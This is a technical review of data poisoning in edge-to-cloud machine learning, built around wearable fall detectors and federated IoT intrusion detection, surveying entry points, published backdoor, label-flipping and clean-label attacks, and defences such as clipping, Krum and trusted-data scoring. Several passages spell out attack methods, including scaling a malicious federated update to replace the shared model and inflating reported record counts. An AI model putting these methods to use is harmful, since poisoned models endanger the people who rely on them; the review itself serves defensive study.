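# Where data poisoning enters an edge-to-cloud machine learning system

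## How training data travel from a sensor to a cloud model

In an edge-to-cloud machine learning system, small devices record data, nearby computers collect and prepare them, and a central service trains a model on the result. Fall detectors, fitness trackers and factory monitors often work this way. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the model learns. An attacker can do this without breaking into the central service, because many people and machines handle the data on the way there.

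*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) describes three tiers. The bottom tier consists of end devices, such as sensors, wearables, cameras, meters and phones, which record the data. The middle tier consists of edge nodes, which are gateways or small servers that collect data from the end devices and may filter, label or train on the data. The top tier is the cloud, where a central service (the cloud trainer) stores the data and trains the model. The terms are not settled, and "edge device" can mean a wristband in one paper and a gateway in another. Poisoning also depends on the role of the edge labeler, which is the person, program or edge node that labels the data before they reach the cloud.

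### The path of one record

In SmartFall, a fall detector from Texas State University, data travel the whole path from sensor to cloud model. *Transfer Learning on Small Datasets for Improved Fall Detection* (Maray, Ngu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with three layers. A smartwatch senses movement, a smartphone acts as the edge node by receiving the readings over Bluetooth and running the fall model, and a cloud server stores data and retrains the model. In the newer version tested in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), the phone sits on the wearer's hip and contributes its own readings, so it is also an end device.

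The watch measures acceleration along three axes every 32 milliseconds. The software cuts this stream into overlapping windows of 128 readings, about four seconds each. For each window, the model estimates the probability that the wearer has fallen, and the app raises an alarm when the average of ten consecutive probabilities exceeds 0.5. The watch then asks "Did you fall?", and the wearer's tap labels the window as a true positive ("yes") or a false positive ("no"). If the model misses a fall, the wearer can press a separate button to report it. The app uploads the labelled data to a cloud server every 15 minutes.

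After three days of home use, Yasmin and colleagues downloaded the feedback from all ten participants, merged it with their laboratory data, trained a new model and put it back on the devices. The laboratory set held 400 falls and 640 everyday movements, and the merged set held 650 and 1,040, so the ten participants' feedback supplied 38% of the training examples. Eight older adults then wore the system for three hours a day. The four with the original model had between 15 and 21 false alarms a day, and the four with the retrained model had between two and four, a large difference, though the groups were tiny. A false tap on the watch would have entered the training data in the same way as any other feedback.

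The mix of records sent along this path affects the model, as do their labels. Yasmin and colleagues also trained a version on all the uneventful windows from the trial, with more than 23,000 everyday samples against the same 650 falls. In offline tests its recall, the share of real falls it caught, was 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the version that added only the feedback. The extra windows came from ordinary wear, so the change in the mix lowered recall without any attack.

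When a device filters its readings before uploading them, whoever controls the filter has some control over a model trained on the uploads. *Energy-Efficient Fall-Detection System Using LoRa and Hybrid Algorithms* (Villa and Casilari, 2025) describes a wrist-worn detector that takes 20 readings a second. To save power, it sends a four-second window of readings only when acceleration passes a preset threshold, and its battery lasts 178 hours. The window travels over LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio link, to a remote server, where a neural network classifies it as a fall or not. Soft falls that stay below the threshold are never sent, so a cloud model trained on such uploads would have no examples of them.

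Labels can also come from someone other than the wearer. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues, 2022) contrasts closed collection with crowdsensing. For one widely used closed data set, researchers filmed 30 volunteers and labelled their movements from the video. In crowdsensing, members of the public send readings and labels from their own phones. Shahid and colleagues put the risk of attack in closed collection close to zero. This is reasonable for attacks by outsiders, but it overlooks the people who do the labelling. They also propose a program that sits between the data source and the database. It compares each incoming record with a small trusted set and replaces its label with the most common one among the nearest matches. This program is also an edge labeler, so a fault in it would affect every record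 that passes through.

In the last step, the trained model travels from the cloud back to the wrist device. For fall alarms, the review *From Biosignals to Bedside* favours running the model on the device itself, which reports to a phone or the cloud when it can. If someone has poisoned the model, every wearer who installs the update gets the same fault.

### Central, federated and on-device training

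SmartFall uses central training, in which the devices upload their data and the cloud trainer trains a model on the pooled data. This exposes the wearers' data, but it lets the cloud trainer inspect individual records, compare them and delete the bad ones. Belgoumri and colleagues note that quality problems are at least easy to detect when the whole data set is open to inspection.

Federated learning removes that view. Devices or edge nodes (the "clients") keep their raw data and send only model updates to a central aggregator. Belgoumri and colleagues set out the procedure in rounds. The server starts with a model whose parameters are θ⁽⁰⁾. In round *t* it picks a set of clients *S* and sends them the current parameters, θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾. Each client *i* adjusts them to fit its own data, usually by gradient descent:

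$$\theta_i^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla \widehat{R}_i\left(\theta^{(t-1)}\right)$$

Here R̂ᵢ is the model's average error on client *i*'s records and η is the step size. The client returns its result, and the server takes a weighted average:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \, \theta_i^{(t)}}{\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i}$$

The weight α usually reflects how much data a client holds, so clients with equal amounts get equal weight. The server repeats the round until the model is good enough. It receives only the parameters trained on the clients' readings and labels, not the readings or labels themselves.

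Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Ensembled Penalized Federated Learning Framework for Falling People Detection*, apply federated learning to wearables and include a loop in which wearers confirm or reject detected falls. Federated learning therefore changes who sees the data, but the wearers still label them. Rao and colleagues also note that plain federated learning works only if the client can train a model, which many wearables cannot. One answer is to move the client up a tier. Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, describe a hierarchical form in which gateways combine the updates from nearby devices before passing them to the cloud. The framework in *Reliable relay assisted communications for IoT based fall detection* goes further by having middle-layer nodes send the cloud their local fall models instead of the raw data and receive a revised model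 back. An attacker at such a node can reach a whole neighbourhood's data, and the cloud never sees those data.

In on-device training, the device that senses the data also trains the model. Belgoumri and colleagues thought end devices were fit only for basic tasks such as running a finished model, but newer work also trains models on them. *What changes after deployment?* (2026) surveys learning on microcontrollers, chips far weaker than a phone's processor, and includes only work in which the device itself can carry out the learning. If the device shares nothing, a poisoned record harms only that device's model, but nobody else can notice the poisoning.

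Real systems combine these arrangements. *SoK*, a 2024 survey of edge AI security by Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, describes central training followed by fine-tuning at the edge on private data. Poisoned data can then affect a wearer's model at both stages, first through the pooled data and later through the wearer's own data.

### Forms of data poisoning

The most widely used vocabulary comes from a taxonomy of attacks written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples. It treats model poisoning as a separate attack, in which the attacker alters the model's parameters directly, for instance by sending a manipulated update in federated learning.

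Poisoning attacks differ in their aim:

- An **availability attack** lowers the model's accuracy in general. A poisoned fall detector might miss falls and raise alarms at random until people stop wearing it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that ordinary accuracy measurements usually reveal such an attack, though perhaps only after training.
- A **targeted attack** causes errors on chosen inputs or classes and leaves the rest alone. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a detector that learns to read a fall from a heart attack as ordinary sitting. Overall accuracy barely moves, so a routine test may not catch it.
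- A **backdoor** makes the model misbehave only when the input carries a chosen signal, the trigger. In the first published case, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels; the trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. For a wearable, the trigger could be a particular pattern of vibration.

They also differ in what the attacker alters. In label flipping, the attacker leaves the readings unchanged but replaces correct labels with wrong ones. For example, the four seconds of a real fall go into the database as "sitting". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the readings but cannot change the labels, which still look correct. Vassilev and colleagues consider this realistic wherever the attacker does not control the labelling. Their example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file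 but antivirus tools assign the labels. An edge node that labels other people's sensor data has much the same role as those tools.

Any of these aims can be pursued with either method, but the number of poisoned samples needed varies. Vassilev and colleagues say that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to ruin a model's overall performance, while a few can be enough to change its output on a chosen target. Clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned samples than those in which the attacker can also set the labels.

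Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data and the model alone and deceives the finished model with an altered input. A well-known example is putting stickers on a road sign so that a car's vision system misreads it. Evasion lasts only as long as the altered input, whereas a poisoned model keeps making errors on unaltered inputs after the attacker has left. A backdoor requires access both during training, to plant the trigger, and later, to present it again.

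Evasion can become poisoning in a system that learns from its own use. Suppose someone shakes a watch to set off a false alarm, which is evasion. If the wearer then taps "yes", that window of sensor data becomes a training example with the label "fall", and the same act has become poisoning. The real incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list are of this kind. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal until it misclassified the family. Both systems kept learning from what the public sent them, as SmartFall does from its wearers' answers on a much smaller scale.

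### Entry points

An entry point is the place in the system where an attacker can first alter or add training data. In *Trustworthy Edge AI*, Sen and Dasgupta (2026) explain that so many entry points lie outside the cloud because edge hardware is harder to protect. Unlike cloud servers, which are kept in guarded buildings under one administration, edge devices are installed in factories, streets and homes. They often run firmware that nobody has patched for years, and may lack the power for strong cryptography.

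| Entry point | Who attacks there | What they can change first |
|---|---|---|
| End device | Someone who has taken over the device, or its dishonest owner | Readings, and labels if the device supplies them |
| Physical surroundings | Someone within reach of the sensor | What the sensor measures, with its software intact |
| Edge labeler | A dishonest labeler, or someone who controls the labelling program or node | Labels for every device it serves |
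| Inside access | An employee or contractor with legitimate access | Stored records, labels or training code |
| Design and manufacture | A designer, chip maker or supplier | Circuits or firmware, before the device records anything |
| Outside injection | Someone with no legitimate access, working through networks, fake devices or open submission channels | Records in transit, or extra records |

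These positions differ in five properties, the most basic being whether the attacker controls measurements, labels or both. A person who tampers with a sensor's surroundings can usually attempt only clean-label poisoning, because someone else will label the data. A corrupt labeler can flip labels but cannot fabricate measurements, while a SmartFall wearer controls both.

The number of records an attacker can reach limits the poison fraction, the share of training records that the attacker has altered or added. General damage tends to need a larger fraction than a targeted error, so an attacker whose position gives access to few records may be able to cause only a targeted error.

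How long an attacker needs access depends on how the model is trained. Wingarz and colleagues report that a federated model can recover once the poisoning stops, so the attacker has to stay active through at least the later rounds. In central training, by contrast, a false record in the database goes into every retraining until someone removes it, even if the attacker had access only briefly.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model, black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing, and gray-box when the attacker's knowledge falls in between. An insider may come close to the white-box case, while someone who steals one wristband probably knows little beyond that device. Experimenters often assume more knowledge than real attackers would have. Shahid and colleagues do so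 to measure the worst case, and concede that their attacker seems a bit unrealistic.

Finally, poisoned data may carry an identity other than the attacker's. Records from a hijacked watch arrive under its owner's name. A flipped label may look like the device's mistake unless the system also records who assigned it. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many participants, and Wingarz and colleagues consider federated learning inherently vulnerable to this. SmartFall protects the wearer's privacy by keeping all information that identifies the user on the phone, but this can make it harder for the cloud trainer to trace a bad record to its source.

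### An example fleet

To compare the entry points, this section uses the example of 100 wearable devices that supply data for a shared fall detector. Each device contributes 1,000 records, and each record is a window of movement with one label, "fall" or "no fall". Four edge nodes stand between the wearables and the cloud, and each node labels the 25,000 records from 25 devices. In the basic version, the cloud trainer pools all 100,000 records and trains the model centrally.

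The fleet is hypothetical, but Yasmin and colleagues' figures suggest how long each device would take to collect 1,000 labels. If labels came only from wearers' answers to false alarms, a device would need seven to ten weeks at the 15 to 21 false alarms a day that older adults had with the original model, and at least eight months with the retrained model. An edge node that labelled every four-second window automatically would collect 1,000 in a little over an hour of wear. Automatic labelling makes a data set of this size quick to collect, but it also means that the labels of 25 people can depend on one machine.

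## Compromised end devices

An attacker can take over an end device through the internet by guessing its password or exploiting a software flaw, and then run code on it. The device holds the credentials for its edge node, so whatever the attacker sends arrives under a valid identity. Encryption keeps outsiders from changing the records on the way, and a digital signature shows which device sent them, but neither shows that a sensor measured the values. The attacker can alter readings, make them up, resend old ones or hold back the ones the model most needs. If the device also supplies labels, as the watch and phone in SmartFall do, the attacker can answer the labeling prompts too.

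An attacker who controls one device cannot change the records from other devices. In the example fleet, one wearable supplies 1,000 of the 100,000 records, so a device that sends only false records produces a poison fraction of 1%. If the attacker falsifies one record in five to avoid notice, the fraction falls to 0.2%. These figures assume that the cloud trainer caps the number of records it accepts from each device. Without a cap, one compromised wearable could upload 10,000 records and supply 9% of the training set.

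A second sensor can expose some false readings. In the version of SmartFall that Yasmin and colleagues tested, the watch and the phone on the hip both record a fall, so a fall that only one of them records is suspicious. This check fails if the attacker controls the phone, because the watch's readings pass through it.

### Botnets in 2026

Criminals already hijack millions of connected devices and join them into botnets, networks that one operator controls. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice, working with Canadian and German authorities, disrupted four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets Behind Record 31.4 Tbps Global DDoS* (2026) puts the number of infected devices at three million or more, including video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers. Such counts are rough, and Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt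 four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) gives a range of one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf alone.

The Kimwolf botnet had taken over more than two million Android devices, mostly off-brand smart TVs and set-top boxes. Most botnets scan the internet for exposed devices, but Kimwolf's operators came in through residential proxy networks, which route other people's traffic through home connections. This let them reach devices that the home router normally shields, so Kimwolf matters most for wearables and home sensors, which seldom face the open internet. The operators also sold access to other criminals, so a poisoner might be able to rent hijacked devices.

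New botnets kept appearing after the March operation. *2026 in IoT attacks* (ITPro, 2026) describes KadNap, malware that infected more than 14,000 devices, most of them Asus routers. In August, *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described a botnet that reuses the framework of Mirai, older malware that has been widely copied. In December, *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported data from the security company Zscaler. Routers and cameras were the top targets, and the attack traffic Zscaler blocked still included attempts to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment.

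These figures show that attackers can get remote control of devices on a very large scale, and that they often get it on routers, which can serve as gateways in an edge-to-cloud system. They are not evidence of data poisoning. The operators flooded servers with traffic, demanded money from some of the victims and used the devices as relays. Televisions and routers rarely supply training data for a shared model. A poisoner also needs a substantial share of one particular fleet, which a worldwide count does not measure.

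### Poisoning through an honest gateway

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, tested what hijacked devices can do to an intrusion detection system for home networks when no other part of the system is compromised. In each home, a security gateway that doubles as the Wi-Fi router monitors the connected devices' traffic and trains a model of how each type of device normally communicates. The gateways are the clients in federated learning. The attacker controls some of the devices, such as a weather station, but none of the gateways.

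The system under attack was DÏoT, and Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018), in *DÏoT*, explain how it decides what is normal. A neural network reads a device's packets in order and estimates the probability *pᵢ* of each packet, given the ones before it. A packet counts as anomalous if *pᵢ* is below a threshold δ, which they set at 0.01. Harmless traffic also contains some odd packets, so the gateway raises an alarm only when anomalous packets make up more than a share γ of a window of *w* packets:

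$$\frac{\left|\{\, i : p_i < \delta \,\}\right|}{w} > \gamma$$

In tests with more than 30 devices, DÏoT detected 95.6% of attacks in about a quarter of a second and raised no false alarms. Its tolerance for odd packets keeps false alarms down, but it also lets an attacker hide a few malicious packets among many normal ones without setting off an alarm. The gateway then uses the malicious packets as examples of normal behaviour. Nobody labels this traffic, so the attacker doesn't need to control labels.

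To measure how much malicious traffic could go undetected, the 2020 team added malicious packets to 7,688 windows of traffic from five types of device until the detector raised an alarm. On average, this happened when malicious traffic reached 36.7% of the benign volume. They then simulated 100 gateways, each with about 3,000 packets from a weather station, and injected traffic from Mirai. With malicious traffic at 35% of the benign volume and hijacked devices behind 20 of the gateways, the shared model classified all the malicious traffic as normal. It also still classified all the benign traffic correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The attack was not completely successful when 5% or fewer of the gateways had a hijacked device.

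Nguyen and colleagues describe these as small amounts of malicious data, which is fairer for the whole system than for a single home. At an affected gateway, 35 malicious packets for every 100 benign ones make up 26% of the training data. Across all 100 gateways, if each has the same amount of benign traffic, the poison fraction is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.35}{1 + 0.20 \times 0.35} \approx 0.065,$$

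or 6.5%. The same proportions in the example fleet would take 20 hijacked wearables, each adding 350 false windows to its genuine 1,000.

Two common defences narrowed the attacker's options but did not stop the attack. In the first test, the aggregator sorted 100 models into two clusters by the distances between them and discarded the smaller cluster. The attacker had hijacked devices behind 25 of the gateways. At a malicious volume of 30%, the poisoned models differed enough for the aggregator to remove them. At 20% they looked like the honest ones, and after three rounds the shared model accepted all the malicious traffic. In the second test, the aggregator shrank large updates and added random noise to the average. The attack still succeeded completely within four rounds at a volume of 20% or more, while the strongest noise cut the share of harmless traffic that the model recognised to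 94.2%. An attacker may therefore still pass both defences, but only by injecting less malicious traffic than the detector alone would tolerate.

The DÏoT paper explicitly assumes that the security gateway is not compromised. It compares the gateway to a firewall, which also gives no protection once an attacker controls it. The paper also assumes that devices leave the factory clean, so that the gateway has some legitimate traffic to learn from before any attack. In the 2020 experiment, both assumptions hold and the attack still poisons the model, because an uncompromised gateway trains on whatever its devices send.

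The attacks on routers in 2026 make the assumption that the gateway is secure look weaker than it did in 2018. Attackers have taken over thousands of routers, and the gateway does the same job in the same place on the network. Unlike an ordinary home router, the gateway is built for security, and the DÏoT paper suggested protecting it with remote attestation, a cryptographic proof that a device is running the software it should. An attacker who takes over the gateway can choose the training data directly and no longer has to hide malicious packets among normal ones.

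### Altered readings with correct labels

Fall detection needs labels. If an edge node assigns them, an attacker who controls only a wearable is limited to clean-label poisoning.

Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, show how little a motion reading has to change to mislead a classifier. They trained a neural network, the generator, to produce a small disturbance δ for each window of readings *x*. The cloud classifier then receives *x* + δ. The generator's training minimises

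$$L = L_B(y_{\text{adv}}, y') + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert^2,$$

where the first term is small when the classifier's answer *y′* matches the attacker's chosen class *y*_adv, and the second penalises large disturbances. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Each window gets its own disturbance, so a defender cannot search for one fixed pattern.

The attack succeeded on 91% of windows in a data set for recognising people by their gait, and on 98% and 97% in two data sets of everyday activities. The disturbances changed the readings by 12%, 17% and 26% on average. Random noise that changed the readings more succeeded on only 7%, 20% and 67% of windows. The attacker also does not need the classifier's training data. When the generator was trained on a separate tenth of the data, the attack still succeeded on at least 95% of windows in the two activity sets, but on only 54% in the gait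 set.

Standard defences did little to stop the attack. Removing half of the classifier's weights left the success rate at 98% on one of the activity datasets. Retraining the gait classifier on disturbed examples helped until the attacker retrained the generator too, after which the attack worked 87% of the time. Chathoth and Lee call the attack black-box, although training the generator as they describe would normally require access to the classifier's gradients. A real attacker who could see only the classifier's outputs might do worse.

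Chathoth and Lee trained the classifiers on clean data and altered only the inputs to the finished models, so the paper tests evasion rather than the data poisoning its title suggests. A hijacked wearable could alter its readings in the same way before uploading them. This would become poisoning if the service later retrained on the altered readings, using its own wrong predictions as labels. It is unclear how much damage that would do, because alterations that mislead a finished model may not affect what a new model learns from them.

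Yang, Zheng and colleagues attack the training itself in *Clean-label poisoning attacks on federated learning IoT*. Ten clients train an image classifier together, and the server picks five at random for each round. One malicious client tries to make the final model put one particular image, the target, into the wrong class. It takes correctly labelled training images from that class and alters them so slightly that a person would not notice.

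The alterations work through the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters. Let *g*_target be the gradient that would teach the model to misclassify the target, and *g*_poison the combined gradient from the altered images with their correct labels. The attacker looks for alterations Δ that make the two directions as similar as possible, while keeping every change below a limit ε:

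$$\min_{\Delta} \; 1 - \frac{\langle g_{\text{target}},\, g_{\text{poison}}(\Delta) \rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{poison}}(\Delta) \rVert}, \qquad \lVert \Delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Training on the altered images also moves the model towards the wrong answer for the target. The malicious client needs a copy of the current model to compute these gradients, and federated learning supplies one at the start of every round the client joins. Yang and colleagues also keep the client's model close to the shared one to avoid detection. They begin the attack only when training has nearly converged, because later updates from honest clients would undo an earlier attack.

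The attack succeeded for all ten target images tested. It took 100 rounds when the client altered all of the data available for the attack, and 200 rounds at 10%. At 1% the attack still worked, but it took 800 rounds with twice as much local training in each. The client held a tenth of the training data, so 1% of its share is roughly 0.1% of the whole set. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 points from 95%.

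These results show how little effort a targeted error can take under favourable conditions. Yang and colleagues used standard image sets and spread the data evenly across the clients, while wearables record noisy movement from people who vary widely. Each attack also affected only one image. They report that the attack got past Krum, a defence that compares the clients' updates, but the table for that test repeats the settings and success rates from the runs without a defence, so it adds little support for that claim.

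### When the device also trains the model

In the gateway experiment, the attacker's influence depended on the share of false data and the honest training that followed. A compromised device that trains its own model can skip that training and send arbitrary values instead. In this attack, called model poisoning, the device's share of the records no longer limits the attacker's influence.

The server's weighted average, known as federated averaging, shows why. Let *uᵢ* = θᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ − θ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ be the change that device *i* proposes, and let its weight be its *nᵢ* records out of the *n* on all participating devices. The new parameters are then

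$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, u_i .$$

Suppose that device *a* belongs to the attacker, who has prepared a backdoored model with parameters θ\*. The attacker wants the server's result to equal θ\*. Putting θ\* on the left and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$u_a = \frac{n}{n_a}\left(\theta^{*} - \theta^{(t-1)}\right) - \sum_{i \neq a} \frac{n_i}{n_a}\, u_i .$$

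The factor *n*/*nₐ* cancels the small weight that the server gives the device. The attacker does not know the other devices' updates, but late in training these updates are small and largely cancel each other out, so ignoring the last term introduces little error.

For example, suppose ten devices with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0. Nine honest devices each propose a change of +0.1, and an attacker controlling the tenth wants the parameter to be 1.0. If the attacker proposes the difference between the target and the current value, −1.0, the average change is (0.9 − 1.0)/10 = −0.01 and the parameter moves to 1.99. If the attacker multiplies the difference by ten and proposes −10, the average change is (0.9 − 10)/10 = −0.91 and the parameter drops to 1.09. An attacker who could guess the honest updates would propose −10.9 and move the parameter to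 exactly 1.0. In the example fleet, with all 100 wearables training in the same round, the attacker would multiply the difference by 100.

An attacker can also exploit the weights. The server cannot see the records, so it has to accept each device's own figure for *nᵢ* unless it weights all devices equally. A hijacked device that reports ten times as many records as it holds gets almost ten times the weight without sending a conspicuous update.

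Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this type, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' constrain-and-scale, in which the attacker controls a client's data, training algorithm and parameters. They consider it less practical than their own attack because it requires taking over the client. That is true when the client is a well-protected gateway, but when a phone or wearable does its own training, an attacker who has taken over the device already controls the client.

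### Limiting and comparing the updates

The obvious reply to an oversized update is to limit its size. In clipping, the server shrinks any update whose length exceeds a bound *c*:

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

With a bound of 0.2 in the one-parameter example, the attacker's −10.9 becomes −0.2 and the parameter moves to 2.07, close to the 2.1 that ten honest devices would have produced. Clipping takes little computation and removes most of the benefit of scaling. It does not stop an attacker who stays within the bound and pushes in the same direction round after round, or who controls several devices. Nguyen and colleagues' poisoned gateways got through because honest training on partly malicious traffic yields updates of about normal size.

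Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot dominate. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the example, both give 2.1 despite the −10.9. Krum adds up each update's distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total, while Multi-Krum keeps several. FLAME groups similar models and clips them.

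All these rules work best when honest devices resemble one another, but the people who wear fall detectors differ. Suppose one of the nine honest devices belongs to someone who uses a walking frame and falls in an unusual way, and its update is −0.8. The median ignores this update too, so the model learns nothing from the person it may serve worst. If the server loosens its rule to accept −0.8, the attacker can also send −0.8, and the server cannot tell the two apart by comparing the numbers.

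Sun, Sharma and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in network data in *FedMADE*. They divided traffic from a laboratory network among 63 client devices according to the attacks each had suffered. Only three devices had experienced web-based attacks and five had experienced brute-force attacks. The shared model recognised at most 13.8% of these rare attacks under federated averaging and two methods meant for uneven data. A defence that discards unusual updates could easily exclude those from the few clients with data on these attacks.

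### Testing the updates on trusted data

Sun and colleagues' answer, also called FedMADE, judges each client's model by its performance. The server keeps a small trusted set, with ten examples of every class, and runs each submitted model on it. For each model it builds a matrix *P* in which every row gives the average probabilities that the model assigns to examples of one class. A perfect model would produce the identity matrix *I*, with a probability of 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The server groups clients with similar matrices and looks for group weights α that bring the combined matrix as close as possible to the ideal:

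$$\min_{\alpha_k \ge 0} \left\lVert \sum_k \alpha_k P_k - I \right\rVert_2$$

Each client in a group gets an equal part of the group's weight. A client with rare but correct knowledge gains weight because it helps fill in a row that the others get wrong, while a client with flipped labels gets little or none because it pushes probability into the wrong column. The share of web-based attacks that the model recognised rose to between 58% and 71%, depending on the type of network and the number of devices in each round.

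The defence also remained effective as the share of compromised devices grew. Sun and colleagues flipped labels on 5% to 40% of the devices, in one series from attack to benign and in another from benign to attack. With federated averaging, accuracy on the affected class fell as the share rose. At 35%, it was 94.4% for attack traffic and 23.2% for benign traffic. FedMADE kept both above 98%. Benign traffic made up just over 2% of the data set, which probably explains why its accuracy fell further.

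In a separate test, 5% of the clients multiplied their model's parameters by factors of 5 to 40 before uploading them, and FedMADE again stayed stable. Scaling the whole model is cruder than scaling a carefully chosen change, so the test does not cover the most capable version of the attack. FedMADE lengthened each training round by less than 5% and added no work for the devices.

In the planned deployment, a gateway manages each device's local model, so an attacker who controlled only a camera or sensor could not flip labels or multiply parameters. "Compromised device" in these results means a compromised client, and an attacker might have to compromise the gateway to control one.

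WeiDetect, a defence from Sameera, Vinod and colleagues (2025), also relies on trusted data at the server. They trained intrusion detectors on 20 clients with very different mixes of traffic, and three of the clients were malicious. In one set of tests, the attackers altered the recorded features of one class and left the labels correct. On the harder of two data sets, altering 10% of that class's samples on the malicious clients cut recall for the class from 76.1% to 3.6% under federated averaging. With WeiDetect, recall was 74.6%. With Krum and Multi-Krum, it fell to zero once the share of altered samples reached 30%. Sameera and colleagues think these two methods probably discarded honest but unusual updates.

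They also tested label flipping on the same clients. The table gives the shared model's overall F1 score when the attackers flipped labels in one class of the harder data set. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Without an attack, the score was 89.8.

| Aggregation rule | 10% of samples flipped on malicious clients | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
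| Krum | 88.9 | 88.1 | 76.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 89.2 | 88.3 | 76.7 |
| Median | 83.3 | 78.2 | 72.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.7 | 82.1 | 73.0 |
| FLAME | 88.8 | 82.3 | 72.5 |
| WeiDetect | 89.2 | 89.2 | 88.7 |

At 10%, Krum, Multi-Krum and FLAME did about as well as WeiDetect. At 50%, WeiDetect still recognised 73% of the flipped class. Every other rule missed that class entirely, though their overall scores stayed above 72.

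WeiDetect scores each client's model on the trusted data, fits a Weibull distribution to the scores and keeps a fixed number of clients with the highest cumulative probabilities. Cumulative probability rises with the score, so ranking the clients by score alone would select the same ones. The selection therefore depends on the scores from the trusted data and the number of clients kept. Sameera and colleagues fault Krum for needing to know how many clients are malicious, but choosing how many to keep in WeiDetect requires a similar guess.

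FedMADE and WeiDetect both measure performance on ordinary examples, which do not carry a backdoor's trigger, so a backdoored model would score as well as an unpoisoned one. A model with one targeted error of the kind that Yang and colleagues produced would also score as well, unless the trusted set happened to contain the target. Neither paper tests such an attack.

### Detection at edge servers

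The cloud can leave some of this checking to edge servers, which are closer to the devices and handle fewer of them. *Edge-Assisted Label-Flipping Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes this for hierarchical federated learning, where edge servers combine the devices' updates before the cloud does. When a client has flipped the labels of one class, its model correctly recognises fewer examples of that class. The edge server compares the recall of each client's model on each class with that of its own model and looks for a large gap. This method doesn't require an advance estimate of the number of malicious clients.

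The server can then discard the client's whole update ("Zero Tolerance") or remove only the part of the final layer that concerns the flipped class ("Zero Masking"). Zero Masking preserves useful knowledge about other classes and does less harm if the suspicion is wrong. In tests on three benchmark data sets, the method identified malicious clients more accurately and with less delay than cloud-based detection.

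A client can try to escape such checks by behaving well in most rounds and attacking in a few. Alotaibi (2025), in *Edge-Assisted Detection and Mitigation of Label-Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning Systems*, addresses this with a trust score based on each client's past behaviour, so one clean round does not erase a bad record. Alotaibi also compares heatmaps showing which parts of an image each client's model relies on. These can help a person see why the system flagged a client. The tests used images of digits, clothing and everyday objects, so it is unknown how well the approach would work on motion data.

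This kind of detection assumes that the edge servers are honest, since the server judges the clients against the edge model. A hijacked edge server could approve poisoned updates, reject honest ones or replace the combined model. In the example fleet, each of the four edge nodes would represent 25 wearables, and the cloud would have only four models to compare. One bad node would make up a quarter of the round, compared with 1% for a single wearable.

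*SHFL* (2024) adds a second check in the cloud. Edge servers rank client updates by their distance from the shared model, drop the most distant ones, one for each attacker they expect, and choose at random from the most trusted clients that remain. The cloud then weights the edge servers' models so that adversarial ones have less influence. This gives some protection, but both checks rely on distance, so clients and neighbourhoods with unusual data can be penalised at both levels.

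*Adaptive Trust Management for Data Poisoning Attacks in MEC-Based FL Infrastructures* (2024) proposes a framework that treats no edge node as trustworthy by default. It validates each node's data before every training round and checks the node's model before including it in the average. Accuracy held up even with many malicious nodes. However, if the data check runs on the node itself, an attacker who controls the node could fake the result unless attestation protects the checking software. If the check runs elsewhere, some of the data must leave the node, which federated learning is largely meant to avoid.

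## Physical access to sensors and hardware

An attacker with physical access to a device has options that a remote botnet operator lacks, and some of them leave the software and credentials intact. Sen and Dasgupta list extracting cryptographic keys, installing malicious firmware and disturbing the device through its environment. Unlike a server in a guarded building, a traffic camera or soil probe has to be placed where it measures, often with nobody watching. A wearable goes home with its user, who can tamper with it in private for weeks.

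Physical attacks are hard to scale because the attacker, unlike a botnet operator, usually has to visit each device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a 2026 review, finds that the most damaging of these attacks typically require access to the device or at least proximity to it. On site, the attacker can leave a working sensor alone and alter what reaches it, replace or move the sensor, or open the device to change its firmware or copy its keys.

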